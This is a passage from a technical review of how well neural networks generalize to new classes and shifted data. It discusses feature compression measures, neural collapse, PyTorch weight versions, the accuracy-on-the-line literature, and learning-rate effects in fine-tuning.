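The ordinary test score gives no information about *s*. Shrinking a distinction is harmful here only because the random variation doesn't shrink with it. Without that variation, the probe could use a larger weight to undo any shrinkage that didn't reduce the distinction to zero, as long as it was trained for long enough.

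*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an extreme case. A network learns to sort ten classes into two groups of five, and it maps every picture in a group to the same point. A probe for the original ten classes then receives only two different inputs. It can identify at most one of the five classes in each group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%, even if the network sorts the two groups perfectly. A network can therefore fail on new classes even when the pictures come from the same source as the training data.

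In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) changed the amount of feature learning directly. They multiplied the output of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks by a fixed number during training on CIFAR-10. When that number is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the features stay close to their random starting point (lazy learning). A small number requires larger weight changes, and the features change a great deal (rich learning).

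Probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as learning became richer, until richness reached about 0.1 on the study's scale, but had fallen sharply by the time richness reached about 1.0. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no such fall. This is better evidence of cause than the correlations from the large grids, because only one factor changed. However, the change was tenfold, in a quantity that few developers adjust.

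### Dimension, radius and utility

To measure compression, Chou and colleagues treat the features of all pictures in one class as a cloud of points. They ask how many dimensions it takes to keep the clouds of different classes apart. Project the features onto a random subspace with *N*′ dimensions, and check whether a linear classifier can still separate the clouds completely. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest *N*′ for which this works at least half the time. A low value means that the classes are easy to separate. For *P* classes,

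N_crit = *P* D_eff / [Ψ_eff (1 + R_eff⁻²)].

The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of independent directions in which pictures of the same class vary. The effective radius R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class centre. Both give extra weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The effective utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has shrunk each class's cloud of points without making the classes easier to separate.

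With two classes, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the dimension halves N_crit. If the radius shrinks to 0.1 instead, the factor of 2 rises to 101, and N_crit would be about 0.2 if the utility stayed at 0.9. But separating the classes takes at least one dimension, so the utility has to fall to about 0.2 or lower. Low utility is therefore a sign that the radius has shrunk past the point where shrinking helps. The formula always holds because the three measures are defined so that their combination equals N_crit. It splits separability into parts but doesn't predict anything about new classes.

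That prediction comes from the experiment in which Chou and colleagues measured the clouds of the CIFAR-10 classes and correlated the results with probe accuracy on new classes. They tested sixteen combinations of architecture, optimizer and probe data. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation for several measures, all taken from ordinary test pictures.

| Measure | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
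|---|---|---|
| ID test accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| NC1, a measure of neural collapse | −0.50 | 0.89 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.95 |

A smaller effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, but in all sixteen cases it went with lower accuracy on new classes. A smaller radius, by contrast, went with higher probe accuracy in thirteen of the sixteen cases. "Compression" is therefore too broad a word for what lowers accuracy on new classes. Features tended to work well for new classes when each class formed a tight cloud that still varied in many directions.

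Chou and colleagues compared 18 measures and then focused on two that did well, so some of the advantage those two have in this table could be luck. They also restrict the claim to networks that have learned the training classes about equally well, because untrained networks also have clouds of very high dimension but poor features.

In the 2025 experiment, Chou, Le and colleagues measured the clouds of the *new* classes. When probe accuracy fell, those clouds grew in radius in VGG-11 and in dimension in ResNet-18, so they became harder to separate. The two sets of results are compatible, because very rich learning may leave few directions of variation in the training classes while scattering pictures of other classes.

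### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

Two older lines of research describe similar compression. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020, appears late in training, when a network already classifies its training examples almost perfectly. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

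- The features of each class concentrate around a single average.
- The class averages move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another.
- The weights of the final classifier line up with the class averages.
- The network gives each picture the class whose average is nearest.

The measure NC1 captures the first property. It compares the variation within classes, Σ_W, with the variation between their averages, Σ_B:

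NC1 = (1/*P*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † stands for a form of inverse. Small values mean strong collapse.

Theory does not settle whether collapse harms accuracy on new classes. Galanti, György and Hutter, in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), argue that collapse can extend to new classes, so that each also forms a tight cluster, which would make them easy to separate with a probe. Their argument requires many training classes and assumes that the training and new classes are drawn at random from the same population of classes. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the five-to-a-point example violates the random-draw assumption because its new classes are subdivisions of the old ones. Collapse removes differences within each training class, so its effect depends on whether the new task needs those differences.

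In the CIFAR-10 grids, the correlation between NC1 and probe accuracy for VGG-19 changed sign with the optimizer. Less collapse went with better probe accuracy under SGD (0.87) but worse probe accuracy under AdamW (−0.50).

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10, then attached a probe to each layer to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The early layers, which they call the extractor, build features that a linear classifier can separate. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress those features, and probe accuracy on the new classes falls. In most of their experiments, accuracy on these classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy fell together with the numerical rank, which is the number of directions in which the features vary by more than a tiny fraction of the largest variation.

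*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) names collapse in these intermediate layers as the likely cause. *Zero-shot generalization across architectures for visual classification* (2024) also reports that intermediate layers separated unseen classes best in most of the architectures it tested. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan cite evidence that the degree of collapse in the middle layers depends heavily on the number of training classes, the image resolution and the use of altered copies of the training pictures, so CIFAR-10, with ten classes of tiny pictures, may not be typical.

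Numerical rank was better than NC1 for comparing whole networks. Its correlation with probe accuracy was positive in all sixteen cases. For VGG-13 with SGD the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for effective dimension, but for VGG-19 with SGD it was only 0.30, compared with 0.94 for effective dimension.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Chou and colleagues took features only from the layer just before the final classifier. If these networks have a tunnel, that layer is the end of it, and a network with poor probe accuracy there may still separate the new classes well a few layers earlier.

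### Two sets of weights for the same architecture

PyTorch, a software library, offers two sets of ImageNet-trained weights for many architectures. The newer set, v2, scores higher on ImageNet, so most people would choose it. Chou and colleagues probed 20 such pairs on nine other image datasets. The table shows the results for RegNet_Y 1.6GF, a mid-sized image network.

| Test | v1 | v2 | Change in points |
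|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 77.95% | 80.88% | +2.93 |
| Pets, 37 kinds | 92.30% | 93.13% | +0.83 |
| Places | 44.72% | 43.67% | −1.05 |
| Skin lesions | 80.49% | 77.56% | −2.93 |
| Food | 73.64% | 69.61% | −4.03 |
| Textures | 69.17% | 65.11% | −4.06 |
| Flowers | 87.46% | 79.46% | −8.00 |
| Plants, animals and fungi (iNaturalist) | 40.26% | 31.87% | −8.39 |
| Cars, 196 models | 53.89% | 40.58% | −13.31 |
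| Aircraft, 100 variants | 42.75% | 25.86% | −16.89 |

In v2, the effective dimension fell from 11.06 to 8.60 and the utility from 0.933 to 0.909. If the radius stayed the same, the formula gives a critical dimension about 20% lower, which is consistent with v2's better score on ImageNet.

The gains and losses may depend on whether training on ImageNet teaches the distinctions that a test needs, though Chou and colleagues did not test this. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes of dog, so Pets is close to the training task and needs distinctions that the network has already learned. ImageNet divides cars and aircraft into only a few broad classes, so a network can do well on it without features that separate one model of car from another, much as in the example with five classes at one point. Distance in appearance doesn't explain the order, because skin lesions look less like ImageNet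 photographs than cars do, yet accuracy on them fell by less than three points. However, the skin lesion test has only seven categories, which makes it hard to compare with the others.

Other architectures show the same pattern. Chou and colleagues report results for eleven convolutional networks in which v1 has the higher dimension and utility. In all eleven, v1 did better on Cars, Aircraft and Flowers, but v2 did better on Pets in nine.

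These comparisons don't show the effect of a small change. The v2 recipes may differ from v1 in data augmentation, in regularization such as label smoothing (which replaces the label "100% dog" with, say, "90% dog"), and in other ways that PyTorch does not always document, so we can't say which difference caused the fall on Cars. The pairs do show that a gain of three points on the ordinary test can accompany a loss of seventeen on another.

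### Predicting the better set of weights

Chou and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for choosing between two sets of weights. The rule favors a set only if both its dimension and its utility on ImageNet pictures are clearly higher, and otherwise gives no prediction. They report that the rule was right in 73% of comparisons, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%.

The count behind these figures needs some correction. According to the paper, the rule gave a verdict for 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons across nine collections. But the paper prints only 14 pairs, and 73% is 92 out of 126. The poster includes a fifteenth pair, ResNeXt, for which the rule was right on five of the nine collections, and this lowers the rate to 97 out of 135, or 72%. The 37% appears to be 67 out of 180, which covers all 20 architectures, including those for which the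 rule gave no verdict. The next table applies three rules to the same 126 comparisons.

| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choose the weights with higher dimension and utility | 92 (73%) |
| Always choose v1 | 85 (67%) |
| Always choose v2, which has higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 (32%) |

The geometric rule is far better than choosing by ImageNet accuracy but only slightly better than always choosing the older v1 weights. The rule's seven extra successes all come from WideResNet-50-2, the only architecture where it favoured v2. For that architecture, v2 did better on eight of the nine collections. Nobody would have known to prefer v1 without distant test data, but a single architecture is weak evidence that the measures can distinguish good v2 weights from bad ones.

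The rule did worst on Vision Transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. It was right in seven of nine cases for the smallest of the three ViTs, four for the middle one and one for the largest. For the largest, v2 had a much lower dimension (8.32 against 9.89) but raised accuracy on Cars from 85.48% to 88.88% and on Aircraft from 46.91% to 55.17%. Leaving out the three ViTs raises the rule's success rate to 81%.

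The ViT pairs also differ from the rest in what they compare. Both sets of weights come from a network already trained on a much larger collection of pictures. For "v1", the developers trained only a new final classifier on ImageNet, and for "v2" they fine-tuned the whole network. Fine-tuning on ImageNet may have added useful detail to the larger networks even as it compressed their features, but Chou and colleagues do not explain the failures.

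Alone or in pairs, other measures, including NC1 and numerical rank, were correct in 62% to 76% of the comparisons where they produced a result, so Chou and colleagues don't claim to have found the best measure.

The advantage of the v1 weights also depended on keeping them frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on Flowers or Cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although the network sometimes learned faster at first with v1. A developer with enough labelled pictures to fine-tune the network therefore loses much less accuracy by choosing v2.

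### Tests that grade new classes by distance

Cars, flowers and skin lesions differ in more than their distance from ImageNet, such as in how many classes there are and how finely they are distinguished. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, built a test that controls for most of these differences. They started from a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and removed the 1,000 training classes and any broader class that contains one of them. They ranked the remaining classes by similarity to the training classes and formed five levels of 1,000 classes each. Every level has about as many pictures as the training set, so accuracies can be compared across levels.

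Their measure of similarity uses WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "tiger cat" comes under "cat" and "cat" under "animal". For two classes *a* and *b*, let *m* be the narrowest concept that includes both, and let *p*(*c*) be the share of all concepts that fall under *c*. The similarity is

2 log *p*(*m*) / [log *p*(*a*) + log *p*(*b*)].

Suppose *a* and *b* each make up one concept in 5,000. Their similarity is 0.46 if *m* covers one concept in 50, but only 0.08 if *m* covers half of all concepts. A new class's similarity to the training set is its similarity to the closest training class.

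Sariyildiz and colleagues probed 31 published models, and every model's accuracy fell steadily from the nearest level to the farthest. The models' ranking also changed. Two small vision transformers clearly beat a standard ResNet-50 on the training classes but fell slightly below it on the farthest level. Methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training pictures and their labels, raised accuracy on the training classes but not on new ones. Label smoothing also softens the labels, so it may have contributed to the losses with PyTorch's v2 weights, though neither experiment isolates it. Models trained without labels did comparatively better as the distance grew, which would make sense if features suited to particular classes cause the losses.

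Other researchers have graded new classes by their distance from known ones for different purposes. *A Closer Look at Novel Class Discovery from the Labeled Set* (2022) studies how well a system can group unlabelled pictures of new classes, and reports the best results when the labelled classes were most similar to the new ones. *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance* (2023) uses a similar three-level test, in which pears and jackfruit are close to labelled classes such as pineapple and strawberry but far from rose and lotus. *How does the degree of novelty impacts semi-supervised representation learning* (2022) compares random splits of the classes, including those of CIFAR-10, with splits that make the known and new classes as different as possible. Brockmeier (2025) sorts test sets into near, middle and far, but measures whether a system can detect that a picture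 is unfamiliar, not whether it can classify it.

Average accuracy falls with distance in these tests, but they don't show that sensitivity to small training changes rises with distance, because they compare published models or learning methods rather than networks that differ only in their seed or by a small factor in one setting. There appears to be no study that compares such networks. The CIFAR-10 networks would suit one, since CIFAR-100 includes classes close to their training classes, such as buses, and distant ones, such as flowers, but Chou and colleagues report only a single accuracy for all hundred classes.

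### Damaged pictures of familiar classes

Chou and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10C, which contains damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. This time ID test accuracy was the best predictor, and high dimension was no longer linked to good accuracy. They present results for six of the 19 kinds of damage, including noise, fog and pixelation, and note that ID accuracy did not predict well in every case.

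The classes probably explain the difference. A network can recognise a dog in fog while ignoring its breed, posture and background, but a probe for new classes may depend on those details. In the 2025 experiment, as learning became very rich, accuracy on CIFAR-10C kept improving along with ordinary accuracy, while the same networks' probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed.

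## When ordinary test accuracy predicts distant accuracy

Ordinary test accuracy often predicts distant accuracy very well, both on the damaged pictures where Chou and colleagues found it the best predictor and on other distant tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large vision transformers, and compared each model's accuracy on an ordinary test with its accuracy on distant ones. One of the distant tests was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers had made by repeating the CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. Such copies tend to be harder than the original. For example, a standard ResNet loses 8 or 9 points on an earlier copy, CIFAR-10.1. But a model's CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted its CIFAR-10.2 accuracy almost perfectly.

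Miller and colleagues then checked whether training changes disturb this relation. In separate experiments, they varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested each network after every epoch, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the data. Each time, the results stayed on the line they had already fitted, which accounted for 99% of the variation in distant accuracy (R² = 0.99). They found the same stability on foggy pictures, satellite photographs and two other distant tests. If small training changes generally made distant accuracy unstable, some of these changes should have moved networks well away from the line.

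### The probit plot and effective robustness

Each model is one point on the plot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and distant accuracy on the vertical one. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes would eventually run off the top. Miller and colleagues therefore rescale both axes with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The fitted line is

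Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*.

Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's distance above this line in percentage points:

OOD accuracy − Φ(*a* Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + *b*).

Suppose that *a* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.3. The line then predicts 76.6% distant accuracy for a network with 90% ID accuracy and 84.5% for one with 95%. A network that moves from the first pair of values to the second gains about eight points of distant accuracy, but its effective robustness stays at zero. A network with 95% ID accuracy and 88% distant accuracy has an effective robustness of 3.5 points. High effective robustness is not useful by itself, however. Miller and colleagues point out that replacing some of a network's answers with random guesses can lift it above the line while lowering both accuracies.

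The fit was close on most of their tests:

| Training data | Distant test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
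| iWildCam animal photographs, pre-trained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

All of these tests use the same classes as the training data, and nobody designed them to make shortcuts learned in training fail. Miller and colleagues list iWildCam among the datasets with precise trends, but its R² of 0.536 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

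They also give a simple model of why a line appears. Let the two classes *y* = ±1 be clouds of points with centres at *y*μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). In the distant data, let the centre move to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and let the standard deviation become γσ. Substituting these values gives

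Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ.

Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. With *d* input numbers, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√*d*, which is 0.02 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. The line fails if someone chooses Δ with knowledge of θ, since θ·Δ can then be as large as 1. D'Amour and colleagues chose their worst-case shifts this way. HANS is a milder case, because its designers targeted shortcuts they expected trained networks to use.

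### Exceptions to the line

The largest exception that Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, where a network decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour and the distant test images come from a hospital not used in training. Networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

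Patches from one hospital resemble one another, and Miller and colleagues tested whether this similarity could explain the variation. They made artificial CIFAR-10 sets from many altered copies of a few pictures. Repetition in the test set increased the variation in distant accuracy much more than repetition in the training set. This would be expected if errors on similar examples occur together, as they do on the HANS templates.

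Random noise added independently to each pixel also disrupted the linear relationship between ordinary and distant test accuracy, with an R² of only 0.44. This may be because independent pixel noise varies equally in all directions, while under the simple model a line should appear if the distant data vary in the same directions as the training data. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as in real CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose to 0.93.

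iWildCam is the exception most relevant to small training changes. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the animal photographs followed a different trend from networks trained from scratch, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning seemed to shift that trend. Two networks fine-tuned with different weight decay could therefore score equally well on familiar cameras but differently on new ones. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite photographs, however, fine-tuned networks followed the same trend as the others.

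### How often the line appears

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked at many more kinds of data. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks of nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and distant data sets. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the data augmentation and the amount of training data, in some cases down to ten pictures per class. The plots fell into four patterns:

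| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Trained on clip art, tested on sketches |
| Vertical line: similar ID accuracy, different distant accuracy | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs |
| Flat line near zero: every network fails | Trained on infographics, tested on quick drawings |
| No clear trend | Wildlife cameras at two locations |

The BERT runs follow the vertical-line pattern. Most networks in these plots had ID accuracy close to 100%, so the ordinary test may have been too easy for differences between good and bad networks to show. Wenzel and colleagues doubt this explanation. If some networks were better overall, the same ones should have done best on every distant data set, but the order looked largely random.

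They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many measurements. One factor appeared almost only in the scores on distant data. It contributed very little to scores on artificially damaged pictures, which behaved much like ordinary scores. A network's accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures may therefore add little information beyond its ID accuracy, which would also explain why ID accuracy predicts it so well.

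Even so, ID accuracy was the best single predictor of distant accuracy among the measures they tried. They never saw higher ID accuracy systematically go with lower distant accuracy, and they still recommend maximizing ID accuracy.

### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower distant accuracy

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where accuracy on distant examples falls as ID accuracy rises. They argue that earlier researchers missed this pattern because of how they chose their models. They took ten networks trained on the Camelyon17 tissue patches with different seeds, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 epochs with ten further seeds. The original training seed made a large difference to accuracy at the new hospital, while the retraining seed made little.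 For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers retrained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, a vertical line replaced the falling lines. Researchers who test only finished networks would see just this vertical line. They would also miss the falling lines if they first discarded every network with less than the best ID accuracy, because the discarded networks may include the most accurate ones on distant data.

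The differences in ID accuracy in this experiment were small, and the falling trend became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added 24,000 classifiers trained with an extra loss that pushed them to rely on different features. Those classifiers show that the same features allow better solutions for the new hospital, but ordinary training might rarely find them. Experiments with more common methods, using ten seeds each, showed inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five other data sets. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports an inverse relation on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colours predict the label in training but are misleading in testing.

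A falling line needs a different cause from a vertical one. In the two-cue model, both cues fitted the training data perfectly, so relying on the wrong one cost nothing on the ordinary test. Teney and colleagues analyse a case where the unreliable cue improves ordinary predictions. Let the target be *y* = *x*₁ + *e*, where *e* is noise with variance 1, and let a second cue be *x*₂ = *y* + *n*, where the noise *n* has variance 1 in training and 9 in the distant data. The second cue carries some information about *e* that the first lacks. A model that predicts (1 − *w*)*x*₁ + *w* *x*₂ has an average squared error of

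(1 − *w*)² + *w*² Var(*n*).

| Weight *w* on the second cue | Ordinary error | Distant error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

As a model gradually learns to use the second cue, its accuracy rises on both tests until *w* reaches 0.1. After that, every gain on the ordinary test lowers its accuracy on distant data. Teney and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in some of their Camelyon17 plots. They call this misspecification, and it corresponds to the structural failure described earlier, so more data from the same source would not help.

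They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with a rising line for mild shifts, vertical and then falling lines for larger ones, and a flat line for extreme ones. They describe this ordering as informal. "Size" here mostly means how many useful cues become misleading.

### Failing groups inside a pooled test

Accuracy on a distant test as a whole can also rise with ID accuracy while accuracy on some of its examples falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched well-known distant tests for groups of examples on which networks with higher ID accuracy did worse. Their method gives each example a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the chosen examples. They trained up to 4,200 networks per data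 set, with many architectures and settings, and used some networks to choose the examples and others to measure the correlation.

On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between ordinary test accuracy and distant accuracy was 0.86 over the whole distant test but −0.60 over a chosen 77% of it. On wildlife photographs from a new location, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 over a chosen 16%. On object sketches, only a few per cent of the examples showed even a weak inverse relation, so the share of examples in such groups varies between tests.

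The X-ray figures are compatible because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on 77% of the images falls, if accuracy on the remaining 23% rises steeply enough. If accuracy on the larger group falls by one point for each point of ID accuracy gained, accuracy on the smaller group must rise by more than 3.3 points for overall accuracy to rise.

The separate networks matter because a search for low correlations will find some by chance. On random examples, the correlation stayed strongly positive. Wrong labels could also produce an inverse relation, because better networks disagree with them more often. But the correlation was close to zero on the examples that networks most often got wrong, where bad labels should be most common. Vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks showed positive correlations on the chosen examples, 0.94 for the X-rays. This suggests that the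 inverse relation comes from what the other networks learned in training and not from faulty examples, though Salaudeen and colleagues warn that it does not make the vision-language models robust.

It is less clear what the chosen examples have in common. The X-ray group included somewhat more patients with certain pleural conditions, but most of the data sets have no such records. The correlation usually stayed positive among examples chosen because another network, CLIP, rated them least similar to the training pictures. Here too, distance alone did not identify the examples on which networks would fail. The preprint says the rising line often results from pooling, while the conference version says only that it can.

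*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which a distant test can reliably measure whether a network relies on a shortcut. It shows that a test meeting those conditions should not produce a strong positive correlation between ordinary and distant accuracy. Most of the popular tests do produce one, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts.

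### How a tight line and a wide spread can both occur

In this invented example, eight networks sort pictures into two classes. At each of four levels of accuracy on ordinary pictures, one network uses the true rule and another uses a shortcut that gives the same answer as the true rule on every ordinary picture. Each network applies its rule correctly as often on distant pictures as on ordinary ones. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on 2% of the pictures in a mild test and on all of them in a hard test.

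| ID accuracy | Mild test, true rule | Mild test, shortcut | Hard test, true rule | Hard test, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 78.8% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 88.4% | 90% | 10% |

A straight line through the same eight networks' results has an R² of 0.998 on the mild test and 0 on the hard test. The two networks with 90% ID accuracy are 1.6 points apart on the mild test and 80 points apart on the hard one. Among the shortcut networks, higher ID accuracy goes with lower hard-test accuracy, because a network that applies the shortcut more consistently makes more mistakes there. Their overall accuracy would still rise with ID accuracy on any mixed test where the shortcut fails on fewer than half of the pictures.

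On the mild test, the networks fall close to a line because the rules give different answers on few of its pictures, and because the networks' differences in ID accuracy are large enough to outweigh everything else. Among only the two networks with 90% ID accuracy, ID accuracy would explain none of the 1.6-point gap.

A model's typical distance from the line, in percentage points, is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of distant accuracy over all the models. When R² is 0.99, √(1 − R²) is 0.1, so if distant accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, models typically lie about 1.5 points off the line. On the 2,000 pictures of CIFAR-10.2, test-set noise could account for up to 0.8 points of this at 85% accuracy. A close fit to the line therefore limits instability. A spread of 17 points, like that of the BERT runs on swapped sentences, could not occur throughout a plot with an R² of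 0.99.

But smaller differences fit easily within the limit. Jordan's 1,000 networks had a real standard deviation of 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, twice that on the ordinary test. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 on the same distant test. If accuracies in their plot had a standard deviation of 10 points, models would typically lie about 0.6 points off the line, roughly nine times the spread Jordan found between seeds. So distant accuracy can be more sensitive to the seed than ordinary test accuracy and still look almost perfectly predictable on such a plot.

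### Measurements that would separate the explanations

With several runs at each setting, researchers could use Jordan's formula to remove the test-set noise and report the remaining distance from the line in percentage points. That distance should be close to zero if distant accuracy depends only on ID accuracy. If the training data leave part of a network's behaviour undetermined, the distance should be larger on tests that depend more on that part.

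Changing a training setting can move networks along the line or away from it. If doubling the weight decay lowers both ID and distant accuracy but leaves effective robustness at zero, the fall in ID accuracy fully explains the fall in distant accuracy. If effective robustness changes while ID accuracy stays the same, the setting has affected something that the ordinary test does not measure.

To tell underspecification from misspecification, researchers would need to keep the networks from every epoch, including those with less than the best ID accuracy. If they plot distant accuracy against ID accuracy, a vertical line suggests that distant accuracy can improve without lowering ID accuracy, while a falling line means that one drops as the other rises. They would also need separate scores for the examples on which rival rules disagree, because a pooled score can rise under either underspecification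 or misspecification. If the rules aren't known in advance, a search like that of Salaudeen and colleagues can propose these examples, as long as researchers then confirm the result on different networks.

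## Which training settings move distant accuracy

A training setting has an effect on distant accuracy separate from its effect on ordinary accuracy only if changing it moves networks off the line that links the two. Few experiments test this for one setting at a time, and the correlations across the CIFAR-10 grids of Chou and colleagues do not separate the effects of learning rate and weight decay. Most of the evidence on single settings comes from fine-tuning, which starts from a network that already has useful features. The settings can affect how many of those features the network keeps.

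### Learning rate

In a linear model, the learning rate need not affect the final weights. Training doesn't change the part of the starting weights that lies in the null space of the training data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) prove in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that the rest of a linear classifier's final weights depends only on the training data, as long as the learning rate is low enough for gradient descent to converge. Pre-training, however, changes the starting weights, so it can change the model's predictions on inputs that the training data do not cover.

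Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers on altered versions of ImageNet and measured their effective robustness against the same networks trained from scratch. Effective robustness was well above zero when the distant pictures contained something new, such as an unfamiliar tint or an upside-down scene. It was close to zero when the pictures contained nothing new and the only change was that a tint no longer went with the right label or some classes had become more common. They used the fine-tuning settings with the highest ID accuracy, and report that other reasonable settings gave similar robustness.

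Fine-tuning settings can still matter for images. "Reasonable" settings exclude extreme ones, and in the wildlife photographs that Miller and colleagues studied, the weight decay used in fine-tuning seemed to shift the whole trend.

The learning rate has a clearer effect in language models. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on conversations that teach a model to be a helpful assistant. They used a range of learning rates and continued each run until the model overfitted, tracking the training loss and the average score on six tests of general ability. Every model lost some general ability. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on these tests.

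The distant tests in this experiment cover skills that the models had before fine-tuning, so a low score means that a model forgot something, not that it failed to extrapolate. Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss rather than test accuracy to compare solutions that fit the fine-tuning data equally well. The models may therefore have differed on new conversations too.

Their explanation is that a large step changes the features more for each unit of loss it removes. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the gradient has size *g* and the loss curves upwards along it with curvature *h*. A step with learning rate η moves the weights by η*g* and lowers the loss by

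η*g*²(1 − η*h*/2).

The movement per unit of loss removed is therefore

1 / [*g*(1 − η*h*/2)].

If η*h* is 0.2, the weights move 1.1/*g* for each unit the loss falls. Raising the learning rate eightfold brings η*h* to 1.6 and the movement per unit of loss to 5/*g*, about four and a half times as much. At η*h* = 2, the step moves the weights without lowering the loss. Rofin and colleagues saw the same pattern in single steps of a real model. The features changed roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the fall in loss did not keep pace.

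The calculation covers one step. Movements in later steps could cancel out, but they did not cancel entirely in the real models. Rofin and colleagues measured the angle between the features' main directions before and after fine-tuning, and at any given training loss, the angle was larger for higher learning rates.

A similar effect appeared in a small artificial network in which each feature's weight is the product of two numbers. The network started with some features the new task needed and some it didn't. Training with small steps kept more of the unneeded features than training with large steps, although both brought the training loss close to zero. The linear theorem doesn't apply to this network, because multiplying weights together makes the result depend on step size.

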